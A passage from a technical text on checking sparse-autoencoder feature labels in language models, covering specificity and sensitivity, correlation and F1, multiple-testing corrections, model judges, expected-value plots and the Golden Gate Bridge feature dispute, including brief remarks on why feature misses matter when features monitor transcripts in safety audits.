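Another way to look for misses is to keep the concept fixed and change something that shouldn't matter. Templeton and colleagues did this by hand with their feature for code errors. It was active on the misspelled variable "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in English prose, so it isn't a general typo detector. It was also active on a division by zero, which contains no misspelling. A few examples like these can rule out other labels for the feature, but they can't show how often it misses the concept.

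Karne's test of Gemma 3 used 300 sentences. The table shows how often (%) features missed each version of a sentence at four depths in the 62-layer 27B model.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8 | 16.6 | 20.8 | 21.3 |
| 31 | 9.2 | 13.7 | 20.4 | 22.6 |
| 40 | 9.1 | 15.6 | 22.2 | 25.9 |
| 53 | 7.3 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 34.6 |

In deeper layers, the features became more reliable on reworded English but less reliable on Serbian. One feature labeled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a visually impaired skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian, but not in Cyrillic Serbian. The column order matches how common each form probably is in the training data. English accounts for 40–45% of web pages in a large public collection, Russian for 6–7% and Serbian for less than 0.3%.

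The gap between Serbian and the other languages is probably too large in these figures, because the features had to be active on English and Russian to enter the test. This selection doesn't favour either Serbian script, so the comparison between Latin and Cyrillic is fairer. Karne also looked only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature active only earlier in the sentence would count as a miss. In some cases a more general feature may have been active instead, which would mean the model still represented the meaning.

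Changing the dataset can matter as much as changing the language. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) looked for features in Gemma 2 that indicate whether the model can answer a question. They selected features using SQuAD, a set of passages with questions, some of which the passages don't answer. They then tested them on four other datasets: similar passages, yes-or-no questions, equations with missing values, and questions about the ages of celebrities and unknown people.

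On SQuAD, the best features were right about 80% of the time and a linear probe about 90%. Results on the other datasets varied widely. Several features did well on the equations and a few matched the probe on the similar passages, but most did badly on the yes-or-no questions. A few features also did well on the celebrity questions, where the probe did badly, so the probe was not a safer choice on new data. Combining several features improved accuracy on SQuAD but did not beat the best single feature on the other datasets.

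At an earlier layer, Heindrich and colleagues found other features that worked well on the yes-or-no questions, the equations and the celebrities, but they had missed these when selecting features on SQuAD. The SAE may split "answerable" into several narrower concepts, such as "the passage contains this fact" and "this person is famous". Accuracy on one dataset can't distinguish these from the general concept, so a label based on SQuAD alone should include the kind of question the feature was tested on.

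### Labels in safety audits

Audits use features for concepts such as deception, and these features are among the hardest to check. Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026) report in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior* that Anthropic's researchers routinely study which features are active in transcripts of interest. They note that this work depends on a clear sense of what each feature represents, and that the standard way to get it is to observe the feature's activity. But observing activity can't reveal misses, where the concept is present and the feature is inactive, and misses matter once the researchers use a feature to monitor other transcripts.

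Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *DECODE*, built a tool for checking labels before an audit. They were concerned that language models both write and grade labels with little human oversight. In their system, three models write labels for each feature and three tests score them. Human experts then read the examples and decide what went wrong. They assign each feature to one of five categories:

- The label describes the feature well.
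- The label misses a shared spelling pattern.
- The label misses a shared topic or tone.
- The feature is active on unrelated texts.
- The feature and a similar one divide a concept arbitrarily.

A better label can fix the second and third problems, but the last two are faults of the SAE. Three experts tried the system on 16,384 features. Nobody could read that many one by one, so the experts labelled a small number by hand and a classifier extended their decisions to the rest. Most of the categories therefore come from another automatic judge. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between the three label-writing models can also mislead, because the models may share biases.

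### Model judges compared with hand-written rules

A character rule takes time to write for each concept, but can then score any amount of text almost for free. A model judge needs only a sentence of instructions, but every text costs money, so studies with judges use samples, which are often too small for rare concepts. Cheaper judges are somewhat less accurate. When Puri and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini with the larger GPT-4o, the two agreed on 93% of the texts that GPT-4o rated as lacking the concept and 79% of those it rated as clearly containing it. They agreed on only 45% of the texts with the concept partly present, which is where weak activations often fall.

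Language-model judges can agree well with people. *C²R* (2026) reports a 97.3% match between GPT-5-mini and human raters, with a correlation of 0.74. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) compares people and language models at picking out the text that does not belong with a feature's activating examples, and reports a correlation of 0.84 between their accuracies across features. These figures are averages, so a judge can still be systematically wrong about a particular concept. Puri and colleagues warn, for example, that a language model may label an English-only feature with just the concept, but mention the language for an equivalent feature in another language. Using a second model from a different company offers some protection. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Qwen and Mistral models write labels and test each other's.

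The way a test presents its texts can also reveal the answers. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examines stored tests from Neuronpedia, a public website for features. In each test, a judge sees texts with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the label. The software marked an average of 1.9 tokens in texts that activate the feature and 3.6 in texts that don't. A rule that only counted marks got 96.9% right, averaged over the two kinds of text, compared with 83.8% for the language-model judges. Using this rule required knowing in advance how many marks the inactive texts carried, but a version without this information still got 90.5%.

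Chen found no sign that the language models used this cue, and did not show that published rankings of features are wrong. But a high score alone doesn't show that the label is good. A simple control is to repeat the test with labels shuffled between features. With texts cut to avoid these cues, one judge's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 on average when given the right labels and 0.013 when given shuffled ones.

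The strongest argument for hand-written rules is that their scores are reproducible. Anyone who runs the Arabic rule on the same text gets the same scores, whereas a judge's scores depend on many choices. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* varied the body of text, the random sample of examples, the model that wrote the label and the label's wording. Together these choices affected scores more than the type of SAE did. For the prediction test on Pythia-160M, the random sample alone accounted for 59% of the variance, and the type of SAE for less than 7%. In three of the four tests, the ten best features in one sample overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as expected by chance. Average scores varied much less, so a judge is more reliable for describing a whole SAE than for choosing one feature to monitor.

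Researchers can also combine the two methods. Huang, Geiger and colleagues used a program for labels about spelling, where GPT-3.5 made mistakes, and the language model for the rest. A researcher could likewise test a judge on Arabic script or DNA, where a rule can be used to find its errors, before relying on it for "brain sciences". Good results on those tests would show that the instructions and scoring work, but the researcher would still need to compare the judge's answers on "brain sciences" with those of human readers.

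## Correlation and other single-number measures of agreement

A researcher comparing many features may want one number per feature instead of two. Bricken and colleagues use the Pearson correlation between a feature and its proxy, which reflects both specificity and sensitivity. The correlation also depends on how strongly the feature activates, whereas the shares that measure specificity and sensitivity separately depend only on whether the activation is above zero.

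### Correlating activations with a proxy

For each token $i$, let $a_i$ be the feature's activation, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the proxy's score is above zero and 0 if it isn't. The correlation is

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})(c_i - \bar{c})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a})^2 \, \sum_i (c_i - \bar{c})^2}}$$

where $\bar{a}$ and $\bar{c}$ are averages over all tokens. It is 1 if the feature has the same positive activation on every token that the proxy detects and is inactive on all others. It is close to 0 if the two are unrelated. For Arabic script, Bricken and colleagues calculated it over about 40 million tokens.

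| Feature | Correlation | Likely source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| DNA | 0.8 | The proxy misses sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing bases |
| Arabic script | 0.74 | Other features take over on "al-" and on the first half of split letters |
| Hebrew | 0.55 | Another feature handles the byte that begins most Hebrew letters |
| Base64 | 0.38 | The proxy also accepts hexadecimal strings, which have their own feature |

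Bricken and colleagues attribute the base64 feature's low correlation of 0.38 mostly to the proxy. A feature active on all real base64 and on nothing else would have this correlation if the proxy accepted about seven times as many tokens as it should. The actual feature isn't active on all base64 tokens, since other features cover some of them, such as single digits. If it covered half of the base64 tokens, a proxy that accepted 3.5 times as many tokens as it should would give the same correlation.

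A researcher could test this explanation by excluding hexadecimal strings from the proxy and recalculating the correlation on new text. If the correlation stayed near 0.38, the feature would be the most likely source of the problem. A low correlation only shows that the feature and the proxy disagree, so someone has to read the examples where they differ to find out which is wrong.

### The square root of specificity times sensitivity

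If the activations are also reduced to yes or no, the correlation depends only on the counts in the two-by-two table. Let $N$ be the number of tokens, $A$ the number on which the feature is active, and $C$ the number on which the concept is present. The Pearson formula then becomes

$$r = \frac{N \cdot TP - AC}{\sqrt{AC\,(N-A)(N-C)}}$$

In this form it is known as the phi coefficient or the Matthews correlation coefficient. Dividing the top and bottom by $N$ gives

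$$r = \frac{TP - AC/N}{\sqrt{AC\,(1-A/N)(1-C/N)}}$$

When the feature and the concept are both rare, $A/N$ and $C/N$ are close to zero. The term $AC/N$ is the overlap expected by chance, which is tiny next to TP if the feature matches the concept reasonably well (1.3 tokens against 810 in the Arabic example). What remains is

$$r \approx \frac{TP}{\sqrt{AC}} = \sqrt{\frac{TP}{A} \times \frac{TP}{C}} = \sqrt{\text{specificity} \times \text{sensitivity}}$$

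Crall (2023), in *The MCC approaches the geometric mean of precision and recall*, proves this limit and points out that ecologists already knew it. Ecologists who study how often two species occur at the same sites don't want a comparison of two meadow flowers to change when somebody adds a swamp where neither grows. Similarly, adding a million English tokens on which an Arabic feature is inactive barely changes its correlation with the proxy.

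In the illustrative table for Arabic script, the four counts are 810, 190, 490 and 998,510. The exact formula and the approximation, √(0.81 × 0.623), both give a correlation of 0.710. The approximation fails for common concepts. If a feature and a concept are unrelated and each occur on half of all tokens, specificity and sensitivity are both 50%, so the approximation gives 0.5, but the true correlation is 0.

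Features with opposite faults can have the same correlation. Suppose one feature is active on 650 of the 1,300 Arabic tokens and on nothing else, and another is active on all 1,300 and also on 1,300 tokens of other text. Both have a correlation of 0.71 with Arabic. If they were used to detect Arabic, the first would miss half of the Arabic tokens, and half of the tokens the second flagged would not be Arabic.

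The correlation also depends on the base rate, because specificity does. If Arabic were ten times as common and the feature made errors at the same rates, specificity would rise from 81% to 98% and the correlation from 0.71 to 0.78. The four published values come from concepts with different base rates and proxies of different quality, so they don't show which of the four features is best.

### What changes when activation size counts

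The square-root formula doesn't give a valid sensitivity for the real Arabic feature, because Bricken and colleagues correlated the proxy with the activations themselves, not with a yes-or-no value. With a correlation of 0.74 and a specificity of 81%, the invalid result would be 0.74²/0.81, or 68%.

For a rare feature and a rare concept, the averages in the Pearson formula are tiny. Leaving them out gives a product of three factors:

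$$r^2 \approx \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \times \frac{\sum_{\text{true positives}} a^2}{\sum_{\text{all tokens}} a^2} \times \frac{(\text{mean of } a)^2}{\text{mean of } a^2}$$

The first factor is sensitivity. The second is a version of specificity that weights each active token by the square of its activation, so a false positive at a tenth of the usual strength counts a hundredth as much. The third measures how even the activations are across the true positives, the only tokens its means cover. It is 1 if these activations are all equal and falls as they vary more.

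For example, we can assign invented activations of 0.5, 3 and 7 to the three levels in the earlier table of 1,000 active tokens. Weighting by squared activation then raises specificity from 81% to 96%, because most false positives are at the weakest level. But the evenness factor of 0.86 cancels most of this gain, so the correlation rises only from 0.71 to 0.72.

Squaring also lets a few very large activations strongly affect the correlation. If one non-Arabic token among the million had an activation of 200, the correlation would fall from 0.72 to 0.46. Even if that token were Arabic, the correlation would fall to 0.48, because a proxy that is always 0 or 1 cannot match such uneven activations. A second correlation, calculated with activations reduced to yes or no, is therefore a useful check. If the two results differ greatly, the sizes of the activations matter, and a histogram will show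 whether a few extreme tokens are responsible.

### Other scores for a rare concept

The table below compares several scores for the illustrative Arabic feature with those for a feature that is active on 1,000 tokens picked at random.

| Score | Arabic feature | Random feature |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation (yes or no) | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| F1 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| Intersection over union | 0.54 | 0.00 |
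| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Accuracy | 99.93% | 99.77% |
| Rank correlation, ties averaged | 0.71 | 0.00 |
| Rank correlation, ties broken at random | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Accuracy is the share of all tokens on which the feature and the proxy agree. It is useless here because nearly every token is non-Arabic and does not activate the feature. A feature that is never active would score 99.87%.

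F1 is the harmonic mean of specificity and sensitivity, while the correlation is close to their geometric mean, so F1 is lower than the correlation when specificity and sensitivity are far apart. At a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 10%, the correlation is 0.32 and F1 is 0.18. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of tokens on which both the feature and the proxy are positive, divided by the number on which at least one is, or TP/(TP + FP + FN). Since F1 = 2·IoU/(1 + IoU), F1 and IoU always rank features in the same order.

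F1 also needs a baseline, because a feature that is active on everything has an F1 of $2b/(1+b)$, where $b$ is the base rate. For Arabic this is 0.003, but for a concept present in half of all cases it is 0.67. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025) accepts a feature only if its F1 on validation data is a fixed margin above a baseline set by the concept's frequency.

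The precision-recall curve shows how specificity and sensitivity change as the researcher lowers the activation threshold. The area under the curve summarises all thresholds, so the researcher doesn't have to choose one.

Rank (Spearman) correlation replaces each value with its position in the sorted list. About 999,000 of the million activations are zero, so the result depends on how the software ranks ties. If all the zeros share an average rank, the active tokens have nearly the same rank as each other, and the result is almost the same as for yes-or-no activations. If the software breaks ties at random, the meaningless order of the zeros accounts for nearly all the variation in rank, and the result is about 0.002.

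### Which scores notice a wrong label

Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by damaging correct labels. In the missing-labels test, they removed the label from a random half of the cases where the concept was present, which imitates a label that is too narrow. In the extra-labels test, they added the label to random other cases until it was twice as common, which imitates a label that is too broad. A good score should fall in both tests. They counted only falls of more than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a score passed if it fell for more than 90% of units in every test. They used real units from vision and language models, and simulated neurons that matched their concept perfectly.

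The table gives the percentage of real units for which some of the scores fell, using "specificity" and "sensitivity" as elsewhere in this text.

| Score | Missing labels | Extra labels | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity alone | 98.7 | 0.0 | No |
| Sensitivity alone | 45.7 | 99.8 | No |
| Accuracy | 23.8 | 70.4 | No |
| Rank correlation | 64.1 | 49.2 | No |
| F1 | 93.7 | 99.8 | Yes |
| Intersection over union | 93.6 | 99.8 | Yes |
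| Area under the precision-recall curve | 95.6 | 99.5 | Yes |
| Pearson correlation | 99.4 | 99.9 | Yes |
| Pearson correlation, top and random examples | 87.8 | 60.3 | No |

Cosine similarity was the only other score to pass. Most of the failures come from rare concepts. For a simulated neuron active on 0.1% of inputs, doubling the number of inputs labeled positive lowers accuracy by 0.001, while F1 falls from 1 to 0.67 and the correlation from 1 to 0.71. Rank correlation failed even on the simulated neurons. It would have equaled Pearson correlation there if tied values had been given their average rank, so the software probably ranked ties in some other way.

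The area under the curve has two versions. One treats the unit's activity as the truth and varies a threshold on the concept's score, and this version passed. The other, described above, varies the activation threshold. It failed only for simulated neurons active on about half of all inputs, so the failure makes little difference for sparse features.

Pearson correlation fails when half of the sample is a unit's strongest examples, which is why OpenAI's 2023 method favours labels that are too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues note that oversampling strong examples is acceptable if the researcher corrects for it. Bricken and colleagues corrected for it when they used rank correlation to score labels written by a language model.

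In a second experiment, Oikarinen and colleagues used units whose correct concept they knew and measured how reliably each score ranked correct labels above wrong ones, where 1 is perfect. Pearson correlation did best with 0.88, compared with 0.81 for F1 and 0.09 for rank correlation. Cosine similarity came second, but it almost stopped working when they added 1 to every activation, which doesn't affect Pearson correlation. Most of the units were in a network's final layer, so the scores may compare differently on SAE features.

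These results favour Pearson correlation as a single score. But a pass only means that the score falls when a label gets worse, and readers can't tell from a lower score whether the label is too broad or too narrow. Specificity and sensitivity should therefore appear next to any summary score.

### Matches by chance among thousands of features

So far the researcher has started with one feature and one concept. Often, researchers instead start with a set of labelled texts and look for the feature that best matches the labels. With thousands of candidate features, some will match by chance.

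With 300 labelled sentences, a feature unrelated to the proxy has a 5% chance of a correlation above 0.11 or below −0.11. Among 4,096 such features, about 205 would be significant at the usual 5% level, and the strongest correlation would be about 0.21, positive or negative. With 40 million independent tokens, the strongest would be below 0.001 in size, so chance can't explain the values Bricken and colleagues report. But tokens from the same document aren't independent. If all the Arabic in a sample came from three documents about football, a football feature could appear to match Arabic script.

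*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) demonstrates the problem on a BERT model with random weights, which has learned nothing about sentiment. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some components of its activations still correlated "significantly" with whether the review was positive. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to human emotions in a dead salmon.

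A correction for multiple tests limits these false matches. One common choice is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The researcher first chooses $q$, the false discovery rate they will accept, which is the average share of kept features that are unrelated to the label. They then compute each feature's p-value, the probability of a match at least as strong if the feature and the label were unrelated, and sort the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest. They keep the first $k$ features, where $k$ is the last position at which the p-value is no larger than $kq/m$.

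Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, proposes another way to control this rate, using artificial features called knockoffs:

1. For each feature, generate a knockoff that has the same correlations with the other features but no information of its own about the label.
2. Train one classifier to predict the label from all the features and all the knockoffs.
3. For each feature, calculate $W$, the size of its weight in the classifier minus the size of its knockoff's weight.
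4. Keep the features with $W \ge t$, where $t$ is the smallest threshold that satisfies

$$\frac{1 + \text{number of features with } W \le -t}{\text{number of features with } W \ge t} \le q$$

An irrelevant feature is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of features that lose by at least $t$ is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant features win by at least $t$.

Enkhbayar tried this on an SAE with 32,768 features for Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The method needs more sentences than features, so he kept only the 512 features with the highest average activation. With $q$ set to 0.1, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 features passed. The formula therefore implies that at most 11 features scored lower than their knockoffs by 0.158 or more.

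Enkhbayar's method tests whether each of the 512 features adds information about sentiment beyond the other 511, so it can reject a feature that tracks sentiment well but nearly duplicates another. It can also miss weak effects. The results therefore don't support the conclusion that about 75% of the features carry no information about sentiment. The 10% limit on false selections applies to the average over repeated experiments, so more than 10% of the 129 features selected here could be false.

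The guarantee also requires a good model of how the activations are distributed. Enkhbayar generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, although SAE activations are never negative and are often exactly zero. The experiment covered one layer and one random seed, and the classifier's 77.4% accuracy was measured on the sentences used to train it. Keeping only the most active features would probably discard rare ones like those for DNA or Hebrew, which are the easiest to check with a proxy.

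### Scoring a chosen feature on new text

Even when the best match is real, its score is usually too high. Suppose 1,000 features all have a true correlation of 0.30 with a label, and a researcher measures them on 400 sentences. If the measurement errors are independent, the best feature will have a measured correlation of about 0.44, but on new sentences its correlation will be about 0.30. This overstatement, called the winner's curse, grows with the number of candidates and with the noise in the measurements. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) derives its size for AI systems that repeatedly choose the best of several proposed changes, and the same reasoning applies to features.

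Choosing a threshold adds to the problem. *MAxBench* (2026), a benchmark for recovering concepts, scores each SAE feature by its highest Matthews correlation over nine activation thresholds. Choosing the best of 16,000 features this way would mean taking the highest of 144,000 scores.

The remedy is to choose the feature and its threshold on one set of texts and report its scores on another. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, selected features on 7,063 prompts and evaluated them on 1,755 others. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) calls a feature found by association a "candidate" until it passes tests on held-out data. Text should be split by document, because two halves of the same article share a topic and an author. In the football example, splitting by token would put the same three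 documents in both sets, so the false match would also appear in the held-out scores.

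## Expected-value plots: which activations matter most

Specificity weights every active token equally, while the Pearson correlation in effect weights tokens by the square of their activation. An expected-value plot falls between these, weighting each token by its activation. It therefore shows how much each activation level adds to the feature's mean and how much of that contribution comes from the concept. The plot originated in the 2020 curve-detector study, where an ordinary histogram made a neuron look largely unrelated to curves.

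### The curve detector

The neuron, called 3b:379, belongs to InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on a large collection of photographs. It is one of ten curve neurons in its layer, each of which prefers curves of a different orientation. Software could not reliably find curves in photographs, so one of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing the neuron's activations. There were four classes:

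- **Curve:** a curve close to the neuron's preferred orientation crosses most of the image.
- **Imperfect curve:** the curve has a clear defect, such as being too flat or having an angle in it.
- **Unrelated:** the image contains no curve.
- **Opposing curve:** the curve is more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation.

The neuron is active for only 11% of images, and the number of images falls exponentially as activation rises. A random sample of 800 images would contain about 88 that activate the neuron, nearly all of them weakly. To avoid this, the researchers divided the activation range into bands and drew the same number of images from each. The classes separated clearly by activation level, and images with strong activations reliably showed curves.

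This result leaves out how common each activation level is. When the researchers drew an ordinary density plot, the strong activations were too rare to see. Most of the images classed as curves also seemed to fall where the neuron was weakly active or inactive, which would mean it misses most curves.

The researchers attribute this at least partly to labelling errors and the rarity of curves, and for the same reason they did not publish a precision-recall curve. The effect can be large. Suppose a million images include 1,000 clear curves, and the neuron is strongly active on all of them and inactive on 890,000 other images. If the labeller mistakes 1% of those 890,000 for curves, that adds 8,900 false curves. The neuron's measured sensitivity is then 1,000/9,900, or about 10%, even though it detected every real curve.

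Weighting by activation removes this problem, because an inactive case has a weight of zero. In the weighted plot, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. The researchers considered this a conservative measure, partly because some later steps in the network keep only the highest value in each neighbourhood, which makes strong activations more important than their size suggests.

The other 45% could be a second function of the neuron, but the researchers suspected labelling errors and noisy images. They traced which neurons in the previous layer had caused the activations, and found faint curves in many images that the labeller had not classed as curves. After looking at hundreds of curves, the labeller had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether the faint curves were real. This explanation is plausible, but the second check was not blind and covered images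 where the neuron was already known to be active. On its own, 55% is only moderate support for the label.

### Calculating the weighted share

Let $p(a)$ be the density of activations at level $a$. The height of the expected-value plot at that level is $a\,p(a)$, and the area under it is the mean activation:

$$E[a] = \int_0^\infty a\,p(a)\,da$$

Colouring the plot by a proxy or by hand labels divides this area between the concept and everything else. The concept's weighted share is

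$$\text{weighted share} = \frac{\sum_{i \in \text{concept}} a_i}{\sum_{i} a_i}$$

The table works through an invented feature that is active on 1,000 tokens.

| Activation | Tokens | On concept | Total activation | Total on concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 800 | 320 (40%) | 400 | 160 |
| 3 | 150 | 120 (80%) | 450 | 360 |
| 8 | 50 | 49 (98%) | 400 | 392 |
| All | 1,000 | 489 (49%) | 1,250 | 912 (73%) |

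By count, the feature is wrong slightly more often than it is right. By weight, nearly three quarters of its activation falls on the concept. The two figures are related by

$$\text{weighted share} = \text{specificity} + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(a, c)}{\bar{a}}$$

where $c$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't, and the covariance and the mean $\bar{a}$ cover active tokens only. Here the covariance is 0.301 and the mean is 1.25, which gives the difference of 24 points. The weighted share is higher than specificity whenever the concept tends to occur at stronger activations. It is lower if a feature's strongest activations are its mistakes, so a gap in that direction is a warning sign.

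Researchers who sample evenly across levels, as in the curve study, need to estimate the concept's share within each level, then multiply it by that level's total activation in the full dataset. Adding up the activations in the sample would give the wrong share, because strong activations are far more common in the sample than in the full dataset. With 50 labelled tokens from each level in the table, the result would be 91% instead of 73%.

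Researchers have since drawn the plot for features of language models, including one that predicts the word "board". Bricken and colleagues used the plot to judge how much the Arabic-script feature's false positives at weak activation matter. They found that most of the total activation comes from Arabic script, but give no percentage. With the invented activations of 0.5, 3 and 7 used earlier for this feature's three levels, Arabic script would account for 93% of the total activation, compared with a specificity of 81%.

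### How much the weaker half contributes

The active cases of neuron 3b:379 follow an exponential distribution, which makes it possible to calculate how little the weak ones contribute. If the mean of the active cases is $\mu$, their density is

$$p(a) = \frac{1}{\mu} e^{-a/\mu}$$

and the share of the total activation that comes from cases below a level $m$ is

$$\frac{1}{\mu}\int_0^m a\,p(a)\,da = 1 - e^{-m/\mu}\left(1 + \frac{m}{\mu}\right)$$

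Half of the active cases lie below the median, $m = \mu \ln 2$. Substituting this gives

$$1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \ln 2) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - \ln 2) \approx 0.153$$

The weaker half of the active cases supplies only about 15% of the total. A feature could be wrong on all of those weaker cases and still have a weighted share of about 85% if it was right on the rest.

The very strongest cases also contribute little under the same formula. The top 10% of active cases supply 33% of the total, and the top 1% supply less than 6%. The ten examples a researcher uses to choose a label are therefore a tiny part of the area under the plot, and they are unrepresentative even after weighting by activation. The plot peaks at the mean activation, and most of its area lies between about half the mean and four times the mean.

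These figures hold only for exponential distributions. If activations were spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the weaker half would supply 25% of the total. A few extreme values would instead reduce the weaker half's share. Adding a single token with an activation of 200 to the table above would increase the total by 16%, and if that token were off the concept, the weighted share would fall from 73% to 63%.

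### Weighting images without a label

Weighting by activation can also measure whether a unit is monosemantic when nobody has labelled it. Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, did this for models that process images together with text. Their score compares every pair of images in a large set:

$$MS = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m\, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

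Here $\tilde{a}_n$ is the unit's activation on image $n$, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and $s_{nm}$ is the similarity of images $n$ and $m$ according to a separate image model. Suppose a unit has rescaled activations of 1 and 0.8 on two images of parrots and 0.1 on an image of a ruler. The parrot images have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.1 to the ruler image. The plain average similarity is 0.37, but the score is 0.75, because the pair of parrot images has a weight of 0.8 and the other two pairs have weights of 0.1 and 0.08.

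Pach and colleagues used weights instead of a fixed number of top images because units differ in how specialised they are. Ten images may be too many for a unit that responds to one kind of bird and too few for one that responds to animals. To test the score, they showed people sets of images from two units and asked which set was more focused on one thing. Over 1,000 questions, the majority answer matched the score 82.8% of the time. Agreement was 56.6% when the scores differed by less than 0.1, which is little better than guessing, and 100% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9.

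The score doesn't use a label, so it can't show that a label is wrong. It is also not very informative for a unit that is active on only two images, because it is then the similarity of those two images.

### Do larger activations have larger effects?

Weighting by activation makes sense if an activation's effect on the model is proportional to its size. This is nearly true in a one-layer model, because a feature adds its activation times a fixed weight to the score of each possible next token. Its average contribution to a score is therefore that weight times $E[a]$, and each bar of the expected-value plot is proportional to the contribution from activations at that level. The plot doesn't show which of two features contributes more, because their weights differ.

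Bricken and colleagues removed the Arabic feature in passages where it was strongly active and in passages where it was about half as active. The feature helped predict Arabic tokens at both levels, and its effects were larger where it was more active.

Even in a one-layer model, a feature's activation has a proportional effect only on the token scores. With a weight of 0.5, activations of 0.5, 3 and 8 multiply a token's odds by about 1.3, 4.5 and 55. Whether this changes the prediction depends on the other features. If they already give the token a probability of 99%, even a strong activation can hardly raise it.

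Bricken and colleagues say that for deeper models the premise rests on conjectures and heuristic arguments. One is that much of a deep model's computation may follow linear paths. Another is that any smooth function is nearly linear over a small enough range, so doubling a very small activation should double its effect. This argument doesn't show how large that range is.

Experiments on deeper models suggest that the response is often far from linear. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions of a model's internal state where the output changes little. Earlier researchers had moved GPT-2's state gradually from one input's activations to another's, and the output did not change in proportion. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) studies the same effect by rotating the state at an early layer, keeping its length fixed,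 and measuring the change at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations have little effect, and this "activation plateau" is more pronounced with more layers in between.

If features behave in the same way, a weak activation has less effect than its size suggests, so the expected-value plot gives weak activations too much weight. The effect may also level off once an activation is strong enough. The table shows the concept's share for the invented feature, recalculated under several assumptions.

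| Assumed effect of activation $a$ | Share on concept |
|---|---|
| The same for every active token | 49% |
| Proportional to $a$ up to 3, then constant | 67% |
| Proportional to $a$ | 73% |
| None below 1, then proportional to $a - 1$ | 90% |
| Proportional to $a^2$ | 90% |

The shape of the curve matters more than the order of the levels. Under every assumption except the first, larger activations matter at least as much as smaller ones, yet the share still ranges from 67% to 90%. The 73% is therefore a rough figure for a deep model. A researcher who needs a better one has to remove the feature at different levels and measure the effects.

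If a feature has a large measured effect, the model depends on something the feature carries, but that may have little to do with the concept in the feature's label. In many language models, a few internal values are far larger than the rest. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that features with large effects are often ones that reconstruct the single direction dominated by these values. Such features also tend to change when researchers retrain the SAE from a different random start.

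### The dispute over the Golden Gate Bridge feature

The Golden Gate Bridge feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet led to a dispute over the choice of weights. A critic pointed out that in the median case where the feature is active, the text is irrelevant to the bridge by Anthropic's own measure, a 0-to-3 rating by Claude. The critic argued that naming the feature after the bridge is like naming water "the drowning liquid", which describes what water does in extreme cases but misses most of what it does.

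Templeton and colleagues anticipated part of this when they played down the low ratings at weak activation. Their best-known evidence that the feature affects behaviour came from setting it to ten times its maximum, after which Claude described itself as the bridge. This supports the label at very high activation but can't show what the feature does at its median. They also report that interesting results typically required values outside the range seen in the data.

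One reply to the critic was to weight by activation, dividing the feature's total activation on text about the bridge by its total activation on all text. This can reconcile the two positions. If activations were exponentially distributed, the whole weaker half could be irrelevant to the bridge and the weighted share could still be as high as 85%. Whether this feature's share is that high depends on how its activations are actually distributed and on the ratings in the stronger half.

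The critic also suggested treating the feature as inactive below about half of its maximum. This would leave a much cleaner feature, but possibly very little of it. Among a million exponentially distributed activations, the largest is typically about 14 times the mean. A threshold at half of that keeps about 0.1% of the active cases and less than 1% of the total activation. The argument from weighting is then a reason to reject this threshold, since it would discard nearly all of the activation that was supposed to matter. A threshold at the median would discard only 15% of the total activation.

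The main objection to both proposals is that other parts of the model may use the weak activations. Suppose a later feature adds the bridge feature to a positive-sentiment feature. Someone who understands only strong bridge activations can explain the later feature when it responds to an enthusiastic text about the bridge, but not when both inputs are weak. The same worry applies to safety, because a concept such as deception might depend on several features being weakly active together, none of them labeled "deception".

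One feature provides some evidence against this. When Templeton and colleagues suppressed the code-error feature on a program with a bug, Claude predicted the output the program would have given without the bug. That suggests Claude represented the error largely through that feature. But they set the feature to minus five times its maximum, a far larger change than removing weak activations, so we can infer little from this about what weak activations do.

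Which figure matters also depends on the use. The weighted share better summarizes what the feature contributes to Claude's output on average, to the extent that the premise about effects holds. If the feature serves as an alarm that goes off at any activation, reviewers have to read every flagged text, and a weak false alarm takes as long to read as a strong one. In that case the critic is right, and ordinary specificity above the chosen threshold is the number to report.

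### Removing weak activations

If weak activations were only noise, removing them would make the SAE's reconstruction worse but leave the model's predictions unchanged. Riggs and Brinkmann (2024), in *Improving SAE’s by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, tested this on Pythia-70M, a small open model. They replaced the activations in one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and compared four ways of removing the weakest feature activations:

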